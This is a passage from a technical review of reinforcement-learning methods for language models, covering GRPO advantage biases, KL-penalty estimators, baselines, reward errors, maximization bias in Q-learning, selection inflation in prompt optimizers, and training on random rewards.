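Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, look at the weight on individual answers. In a group with n⁺ correct and n⁻ wrong answers, the advantages are

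$$\hat A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}, \qquad \hat A^- = -\sqrt{n^+/n^-}.$$

A lone correct answer in a group of 16 therefore gets a weight of √15, or 3.87, while one in an evenly split group gets 1. Part of this difference is legitimate, because with rewards of 0 and 1, subtracting the mean without dividing already gives weights of 0.94 and 0.5. The division roughly doubles the ratio between them.

When only one sampled answer is correct, it may be a lucky guess. Suppose a model works out the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Its success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5%, and 69% of its correct answers are guesses. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing *spurious*, and argue that GRPO trains the model to guess by giving rare successes large weights.

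The argument mixes an error in the reward with an error in the optimizer. A checker that looks only at the final answer rewards lucky guesses under any update rule, so that error is in the objective. On any one prompt, dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the average update, so it cannot by itself favour guessing over reasoning. It does give more weight to prompts where successes are rare, and in a small group one lucky answer can then supply the entire positive part of the update.

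Guessing the right answer is easy on multiple-choice questions and much harder on most others. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of a set of about 7,400 mathematics problems as having answers from a limited range, but a random guess at a whole number between −100 and 100 succeeds only 0.5% of the time. Always answering "2" scores 2.69%. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, so picking among them at random would succeed about 2% of the time, not the 20.6% that Wang and colleagues report.

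Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same weight and scales the weights of wrong answers so that the two sides cancel. On a model with half a billion parameters, it averaged 36.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. The largest gains were on questions with few possible answers, as the theory predicts, and accuracy on one open-answer benchmark fell by 3 points. Some of the gains rest on very few questions. The 6-point gain on SAT mathematics is consistent with a 32-question test, where it would mean two more correct answers. The results table also uses each run's best checkpoint, though the plots show SignBalance ahead for most of training on three of the multiple-choice benchmarks.

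These results are weak evidence that the division is the cause. Dr. GRPO also omits the division, but it averaged 34.2% in the same comparison, level with GRPO. SignBalance does not restore the exact gradient either. Its weights for large groups imply that it climbs −log(1 − p), which puts the least weight on prompts that the model rarely solves. Its advantage may come from that shift towards easier prompts.

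### Groups with no contrast

When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Trainers often discard such groups. With a true success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, 43% of groups contain no correct answer. The groups that remain have at least one, so their average reward is higher than 0.1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar R \mid \text{kept}] = \frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G} = \frac{0.1}{0.57} \approx 0.176.$$

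Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, formalize this as a theorem about mean-centred advantages with rewards of 0 or 1. Among kept groups, the estimated advantage is on average lower than the true advantage when p is below 1/2, equal to it when p is exactly 1/2, and higher when p is above 1/2. If p is below 1/G, the estimate is too low in every kept group, because even one correct answer raises the baseline to 1/G. As a corollary, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit on average, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty.

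The theorem holds only for kept groups. As Yang and colleagues point out, the baseline is unbiased over all groups, including the discarded ones. In the example above, a correct answer in a kept group gets an average advantage of 0.79 when its true advantage is 0.9. This shortfall of one eighth equals the harmless shrinkage from including an answer's own reward in the mean. A wrong answer gets −0.17 when its true advantage is −0.1. Kept groups therefore produce a larger update overall than the exact gradient would, and discarded groups contribute nothing. Averaged over both, the update is 7/8 of the exact gradient whatever the prompt's difficulty, so it points in the same direction.

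The direction also stays the same if the trainer replaces discarded groups with groups for newly drawn prompts. Hard prompts then enter the batch less often but have a larger effect on the update when they do, and the two effects cancel. The direction would change if the trainer kept sampling the same prompt until a group showed some contrast, because this would give extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

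Yang and colleagues propose a method that tracks the model's success rate over time and adjusts the advantages by difficulty. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This suggests that more emphasis on hard prompts is useful, but plain mean-centred training can benefit from that emphasis even if it was not biased against those prompts.

### Estimating the KL penalty

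The exact KL divergence between a model and its reference is a sum over every possible answer, so trainers estimate it from the answers they sample. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's. The common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r-1-\log r.$$

The average of k1 is the divergence by definition. Since the reference probabilities sum to one, r averages 1 under the current model, so the extra r − 1 in k3 adds nothing on average. Many trainers prefer k3 because this term makes the estimate less noisy and keeps it from going negative.

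An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Training changes both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample occurs, so the gradient of the average has two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

If a programmer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and computes only the first term. Subtracting k from the reward instead produces only the second term. For a one-token example, suppose the current model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to the first token's score is 0.222.

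| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when added to the loss | Gradient when subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

With k1 in the loss, the gradient for each sample is ∇ log π. This averages to zero for the same reason that a constant baseline cancels, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference. With k3 in the loss, the average is the gradient of the *forward* KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models. It pulls in the right direction but with a different strength. If the current model's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the pull would be 0.49, more than ten times the correct 0.045. With k3 in the reward, the sign is wrong in this example, so the penalty pushes the model further from the reference. With k2 in the loss, the average gradient is exactly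 right, although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence itself.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using four penalty strengths and freshly sampled answers. With k3 in the reward, training partially or completely collapsed at every strength. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs with no penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, the only unbiased choice of the four, and with k3 in the loss, the form GRPO popularized.

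Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At the weakest penalty, the Qwen model scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions outside its training domain. The Llama model gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Bias may not account for the whole difference, because k3 in the loss can pull much harder than k1 in the reward at the same nominal strength, and performance fell as the penalty got stronger.

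Bias does not fully predict stability either. Shah and colleagues also trained models on answers generated by versions of the model several updates old, a common way to keep hardware busy. All four choices are biased in this setting, but the same two remained stable and also stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

A single-token example also leaves out how an early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore their KL terms. Yao and colleagues show that a KL penalty in the loss ignores this effect even when the samples are fresh. Their correction adds the KL terms of all later tokens to each token's weight. In their main experiment with a large model, the correction raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct.

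Yao and colleagues also warn against putting the penalty in the reward, but their objection applies when advantages are divided by the standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales up these small KL differences into full-sized advantages, however weak the penalty was meant to be. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who used a baseline without that division in their experiments with freshly sampled answers.

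The ranking of estimators is different again in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on Sudoku in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. Reward collapsed to zero with k1, stagnated with k3 and rose steadily with k2. They attribute k3's failure to its exponential term, which becomes extreme when r compares whole answers instead of single tokens.

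### Baselines and early commitment

An update can be right on average and still lead to the wrong policy. The usual account of baselines is that they only reduce the variance of the update. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing baselines that give the same variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, minimized at some value b*, so b* + ½ and b* − ½ give the same variance as well as the same average update.

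The experiment used a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown rewards. The three options gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially had only about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best one. It learned by *natural* policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the option chosen, so that rare choices cause large changes. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended on the best option. Some runs settled on the 0.7 option with the lower baseline, and some also did so with b*, the baseline with the least noise.

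The sign of the update explains the difference. If the baseline is 0.2, choosing the 0.7 option gives an advantage of +0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. Repetition can make the policy nearly certain before it has tried the best option often enough. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. If the baseline is 0.85, the 0.7 option gives −0.15 and the best option gives +0.15, so the update favours the best option whichever one the agent chooses.

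For natural policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the trap can be permanent. In a bandit with two options worth 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline below zero, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse option forever. In simulations with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs ended on the worse option, and larger steps made this more common. They also prove that there is a three-option bandit in which the least noisy baseline can fail while a noisier one succeeds with probability 1. Standard convergence theorems do not rule out these failures because they require bounded noise, and here the noise grows without limit as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

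The cause is a feedback loop in which a bad update changes which options the agent samples, and those samples determine the next update. The policy is guaranteed to converge for any bounded baseline if the agent samples every option often enough and the weights are corrected for the altered sampling frequencies.

A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was in the farthest room. With lower baselines, the agent's behaviour became predictable sooner, and with the lowest it got stuck without reaching any goal. With higher baselines, the agent earned more reward but did not fully converge on the best route. The theorem about permanent traps does not directly apply to language models, which are usually trained with ordinary policy gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient eventually escapes in the two-option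 case, but they found that in practice it can stay near the wrong option for a very long time.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about language models trained on graded rewards. If four answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, their mean is −1.75, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75 even though it is a failure. They regard this as a flaw in GRPO's baseline. But the positive advantage is correct for the specified reward, since −1 is better than the model's usual result and the exact gradient would also favour that answer. If the designers did not want a better failure to count as progress, the flaw is in the reward.

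Their remedy, CoRPO, nevertheless changes the optimizer. It never lets the baseline fall below the lowest score that counts as correct, so failures always have negative advantages. This raises the baseline for prompts the model does badly on, which should make the model slower to commit to a solution. CoRPO models trained on code did better on mathematics than GRPO-trained ones, and those trained on mathematics did better on code.

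### When exact gradients stall

Removing both bias and noise still does not guarantee quick progress. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient with exact gradients, very small steps and a single prompt. Each possible output y has its own score, which determines its probability, and that score changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y)-V\bigr),$$

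where V is the policy's current average reward. An output's growth depends on how common it already is as well as how good it is.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and 79 bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. The average reward is −0.62, so the best output has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42. But each output's score changes in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the mediocre output's score grows more than 17 times as fast. The best output loses probability as the mediocre one gains it. Once the mediocre output has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output's advantage is only about 0.2. Its probability is also tiny by then, so training almost stops.

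Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. They compare training on the true reward with training on an incorrect reward that differs only in giving the mediocre output the lowest possible score. If the best output is rare enough at the start, training on the incorrect reward reaches near-optimal *true* reward sooner, by an arbitrarily large margin. In the example, the mediocre output would now have a slightly negative advantage, and only the best output would gain probability.

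The same reward would not cause this trap under exact natural policy gradient. That method divides each output's update by its probability, which cancels the factor π(y). Each score then grows at a rate set only by the output's advantage, so the best output's score grows fastest from the start. But when updates are sampled, natural policy gradient is the method that can commit permanently to a bad option. The harm done by a feature of the reward therefore depends on the optimizer.

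Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on ordinary policy gradient:

- **Harmful** errors include a top score for a bad output, which is the standard case of reward hacking. A middling score for a bad output that the model already produces often is also harmful, because training can stall there.
- **Benign** errors include a wrong score that is still below the model's average, and a wrong score for an output that the model almost never produces.
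- **Beneficial** errors include a low score for a common, mediocre output.

This matters for evaluating reward models. Developers usually count how often a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one, and treat every mistake alike. Shang and colleagues did not penalize mistakes in which the worse answers scored below the language model's average. They then trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the results better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The mechanism the theory describes is real, but it doesn't explain most of the variation between reward models.

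They also tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards worked. In some further cases of unequal difficulty, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

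## Experiments that re-score the chosen winner on fresh data

To measure a selection gap, an experimenter chooses a winner on one sample and scores it again on another using the same rule. The second sample must not influence the choice, so an experimenter who switches winners after seeing the new scores needs a third sample.

Q-learning, the algorithm from the grid example with the two pits, picks the action with the highest estimated value every time it updates an estimate, so researchers encountered this problem with it well before language models.

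### Maximization bias in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Because of the optimizer's curse, that maximum is too high on average, and in Q-learning the excess also spreads. The inflated maximum for one state enters the estimate for the state before it, and that estimate enters the targets of still earlier states. Researchers call this *maximization bias*.

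*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how large the bias can get in roulette. The agent can walk away with $0 or place one of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. But a bet on a single number that wins on its first trial looks worth $35. With a discount factor of 0.95, the next target for every bet then includes about $33 of imaginary future winnings. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning's estimated value for every bet was between $22.63 and $22.67. This version weights all past targets equally, so the inflated early ones continue to affect the estimates. When recent targets had more weight, the estimates were still above $9.50.

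Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, that learn from separate experience. When A needs a target, A picks the next action and B supplies its value:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_B\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s', a')\bigr).$$

An action that A overrates by luck is no more likely than any other to be overrated by B, so B's estimate of the chosen action's value is unbiased, which removes the disappointment. That estimate can still be too low as an estimate of the *best* action's value, because A may have chosen a worse action, and using a second estimator doesn't remove that regret.

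Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, extended the argument from random noise to errors of any kind. Take a state with m actions that are all truly worth V\*. Suppose the errors in the estimates sum to zero and their average square is C, which is greater than zero. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V^* + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

With four actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is at least 0.58 too high. The overestimate is exactly 0.58 when three estimates are 0.58 above the truth and the fourth is 1.73 below it, and any other arrangement makes it larger. The theorem involves no probability, so it also applies to a network that is too simple to fit its data, or one that fits the data but is wrong between the data points. The bound shrinks as the number of actions grows, but the typical overestimate increases. If the errors are independent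 and uniform between −1 and 1, the average overestimate with m actions is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN trains one copy of its network and computes targets with an older copy, which it replaces at intervals. Their variant, Double DQN, differs only in having the current copy pick the action for the target, while the older copy supplies that action's value.

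"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared each agent's value estimates with the rewards it collected when run after training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew enormously, and the agent's scores fell as they did. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate. Its median score was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Both agents had the same rewards and used settings that suited DQN, so the update rule explains the improvement.

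Inflated value estimates do not always hurt performance. If every action's value is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions stays the same. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating future reward. Double DQN did worse than DQN in some games, including Centipede, where it scored 21% and DQN scored 63%.

Double DQN only partly separates choosing from evaluating, because the older copy of the network shares many of the current copy's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two value functions that learn from each other, as in the original remedy. Across 57 Atari games, their method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 and performed better in 47. Its two value functions share most of one network. When each function had its own network, the estimates often became too low, and the overall improvement over Double DQN shrank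 from 31% to 23%. In tests on 11 games, also giving each separate network its own store of experience reduced overestimation further, but the agents played substantially worse, so separating the estimators also affects how well the networks learn.

Even an unbiased evaluation of the chosen action can keep an agent from learning the best policy. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 per step, or move to the second state and earn 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Each estimate has a random error between −1 and 1.

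Suppose the agent currently values the first state at 100.16. Staying for one more step looks worth 100.26, and moving looks worth 100. This difference is small relative to the errors, so the agent wrongly moves 38% of the time. The true value of behaving that way is 100.16, so on average the update leaves the estimate unchanged. The correct value of 110 is also a fixed point, but an agent near 100.16 may take a long time to reach it.

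### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang applied the two-sample design to a loop that carries its winner into the next round. In each of 20 rounds, a language model received its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop adopted the best version if it beat the current instruction on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same in every round. The fresh scores came from another 600 items not used for selection.

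The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in writing before the main study, which ran each condition eight times. The table gives the results in percentage points. "Real gain" is the improvement on the 600 held-out items, and "inflation" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

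| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The best-supported hypothesis was that inflation falls with more selection items. The drop in inflation from 16 items to 256 was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. In a set of 16, each item counts for 6.25 points, so two or three lucky answers are enough to produce the inflation in the table.

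The Banking77 runs with 16 items clearly show over-optimization without a bad reward. Scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy under the same grading rule barely changed.

The evidence for the other hypotheses was weaker. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC with both models, but no detectable improvement on GSM8K. In an earlier exploratory study, loops with 16 items made the model about 5 points worse on Banking77. In the main study, the average loss was 0.6 points, well within chance.

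Stricter rules for accepting a new instruction did not help either. This was surprising, because most of the rewrites did harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang compared three rules with the simple "keep it if it scores better", known as greedy acceptance. With 16 selection items:

- A Bayesian rule, which shrank measured gains using results from pilot runs, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average.
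- Choosing on one half of the selection set and confirming on the other ended 1.6 points below.
- A standard significance test almost never accepted anything, which cost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC with the two models.

The first two averages could be due to chance, so they show no benefit but don't establish harm. Yet the Bayesian rule had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision when the researchers replayed individual decisions from earlier runs and drew new items for each one.

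### Reusing the selection set

One possible explanation is that reusing the same items already makes greedy acceptance strict. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection items (75%) right, partly by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% will get about 11 right on average, so it needs luck on the same items to win and will usually lose. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It can block real improvements, but when most rewrites are harmful, it also keeps many bad ones out.

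The size of the errors fits this account. With 16 items, scores overstated the real gain of rewrites accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average. A model of the winner's curse, with parameters taken from separate pilot runs, gave 9.0, although it missed by several points in individual settings. Scores overstated the gain by only 5.2 points for rewrites accepted later, which were compared with an instruction the loop had already chosen on the same items. The model gives 9.7 for these rewrites if each round uses fresh items. Each acceptance still added some error, so the current instruction's score was inflated by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 in the last ten.

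A small experiment tested drawing a new selection set every round instead of reusing one, with three runs on a single setting, TREC with 64 items. The loop accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 when it reused its items, and the share that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%. The final real gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. There is good evidence for using fresh items in the final measurement, but not for using them in every decision.

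Shrinking each accepted gain according to the spread and noise of that round's scores, which the loop already records, removed most of the average overstatement. But errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points remained in individual settings, because chance error in the current instruction's score affects every comparison in a round, and shrinkage within the round cannot detect it. Scoring the first and latest instructions on the 64 unused items described earlier does detect it, and takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 items uses to choose instructions.

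### Prompt optimizers

The same inflation appears in two widely used tools for improving prompts. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and write new instructions, then returns the instructions that score best on a validation set it reuses throughout. Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations.

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
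|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. Part of the excess on TREC arose because, on the small sets, the starting instruction happened to score about 5.5 points below its true accuracy. Estimating improvement therefore requires scoring both the starting instruction and the winner on fresh data. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these results do not cast doubt on its published gains.

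More validation items made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not improve its final instructions. The budget was fixed, so a larger validation set left less for search. In longer runs of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had 91 candidates to choose from with 16 validation items and only 9 with 256. Having fewer candidates roughly offset the benefit of choosing among them more accurately.

MIPROv2, the other tool, first writes a list of candidate instructions and then searches within it. The list was almost the same whether the validation set had 256 items or 16, so the comparison mostly shows how well the tool chose from the list. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77, where the candidates barely differed, the instructions chosen with 16 items were 1.6 points worse than the starting instruction, although their validation scores showed a gain of 5 points.

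A winner's score can also exceed a reference for reasons other than luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and search method. For law prompts from random search, the winner's score and the reference led to the same conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 15 of 44 cases.

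Their reference, however, is the expected score of a prompt picked at random from a shortlist, with slightly higher odds for better prompts, rather than the winner's score on fresh items. A prompt that scores 10 percentage points higher is only about 11% more likely to be picked. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a prompt that really is better than average will exceed it without any luck.

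The same experiments include a more direct comparison, in which the best prompt is chosen on half the items and scored on the other half, with the scores averaged over ten random splits. The winner's original score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that average. This difference probably overstates the selection gap slightly, because choosing on half the items leads to slightly worse choices. Most of the 3.1 points in the largest case therefore came from the choice of reference.

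### Flaws that fresh samples repeat

Adding more fresh samples cannot reveal a flaw in the scoring rule, because every new score contains the same flaw. The Atari agents, for example, trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a large bonus counted no more than a small one. Running a finished agent for longer and adding up its clipped rewards would repeat that distortion. Finding out how much the clipping hurt performance requires a separate measure, such as the actual game scores.

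The TREC results leave a similar question open. The scorer uses the first line of an answer if it matches a label, and otherwise the last label anywhere in the answer. A model that gives the right label in a sentence and then mentions another therefore gets no credit. With 256 selection items, the loops raised the smaller model's accuracy by 24.2 points. A handwritten instruction that defined all 50 labels raised it only from 10.5% to 11.3%.

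The loops' best instructions described broad categories, gave worked examples and restricted the format of the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that are easier for the scorer to read rather than from better classification. The same scorer graded the 600 held-out items, so we can't tell these explanations apart from those scores, but grading a sample of the answers by hand could help separate them.

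## Experiments that train on random rewards

Fresh samples can reveal the luck behind a winning score, but not whether the update rule has been pushing the model in a direction the reward doesn't favor. Researchers can test for such a push by training on a reward that contains no information. If a coin flip decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, every policy has the same expected reward, so any systematic change in the model must come from the optimizer, the model's existing tendencies, or the way researchers measure the result.

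### Why coin flips should teach nothing

Under GRPO, a coin-flip reward gives an answer a positive advantage about half the time and a negative one the other half, whatever the answer is. Because the advantage A does not depend on the answer y, the average update without clipping splits into two factors, and the first is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = 0.$$

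It makes no difference if the model usually answers correctly, because then most of the rewarded answers and most of the penalized ones are correct.

The argument still holds if the trainer divides each answer's contribution by its length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A test with random rewards therefore cannot detect the length and difficulty biases described earlier.

An average update of zero also does not guarantee that average behaviour stays the same, because individual updates still move the model at random, and equal moves in opposite directions can have unequal effects. Suppose a model uses a bad answer format 90% of the time. Raising the score behind that choice by 1 increases the share to 96%, and lowering it by 1 reduces the share to 77%. The average of the two is about 86%, so the bad format becomes less common on average even though the changes in score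 cancel out.

### Large gains for one family of models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They kept the training problems fixed and changed only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
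|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points whether the probability of reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a rewarded one, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 prompts. Nearly all the training therefore came from single answers picked at random. A probability of zero produced no change, because every answer in a group then gets the same reward.

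Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it improved by 10.2 points when coin flips decided its rewards. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's release, reward schemes other than rewarding correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions.

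Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a behavior they call *code reasoning*. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output without being able to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. This is only a rough estimate, because the model may use code more often on easier questions.

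A test without any training supports the connection. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Reinforcing a model's existing habits would thus help one model and could harm another.

### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Random rewards do not systematically favor code, so something else must make code more frequent. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping does this. They use each batch of 1,024 answers for eight successive updates, so clipping can take effect from the second update on. The table shows what happens to a token when the clipping limit is 20%.

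| New probability divided by old | If the answer was rewarded | If the answer was penalized | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None, because of clipping | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None, because of clipping | Down | Down |

On average, clipping pulls tokens back into the band, but the band affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so it is never pushed down. It can still be pushed up if it falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.01 can be pushed down once it rises above 0.012. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, had already noted this asymmetry for training with real rewards.

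The numbers for a single token don't account for probabilities having to sum to one. Suppose the model chooses between two options with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. If the likely option falls to 0.82, the unlikely one rises to 0.18, or 1.2 times its old value, and clipping starts to push it back down. If the likely option rises to 0.88, the unlikely one falls to 0.12, and clipping starts to push it back up. The score behind the choice has to change by about 0.22 to reach the first limit and about 0.26 to reach the second. The push is also about 40% stronger at the first limit, so clipping resists losses by the likely option more than gains.

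In this example, the upper limit on the unlikely option protects the likely one, and the lower limit does the opposite. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random rewards to study the two limits in isolation, and finds that the lower limit increases entropy and the upper limit decreases it. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, so a model with low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time.

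The effect on entropy also matters with real rewards. In the first experiments reported in *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly and the sampled answers to some prompts became nearly identical. *DAPO* addressed this by raising only the upper limit. *Learning on the Job* (2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems. With both limits at 20%, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy was poor. Raising the upper limit to 28% made entropy rise and greatly improved accuracy.

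To check whether clipping caused the gains from coin-flip rewards, Shao and colleagues disabled it in three ways. They deleted it from the code in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update, which means clipping has no effect. Averaged over several random seeds, runs without clipping showed no meaningful improvement under any of the three methods, while runs with clipping improved consistently.

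That comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change in any direction. Deleting the clipping code kept the number of updates the same, and the results varied widely, with some runs reaching high accuracy. The original paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues presents clipping bias as the explanation.

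### Memorized test problems

Clipping may strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, but that raises a test score only if those tendencies lead to right answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen models' tendencies lead to right answers on MATH-500 because the models saw its problems during pretraining. They tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue.

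| Model and benchmark | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

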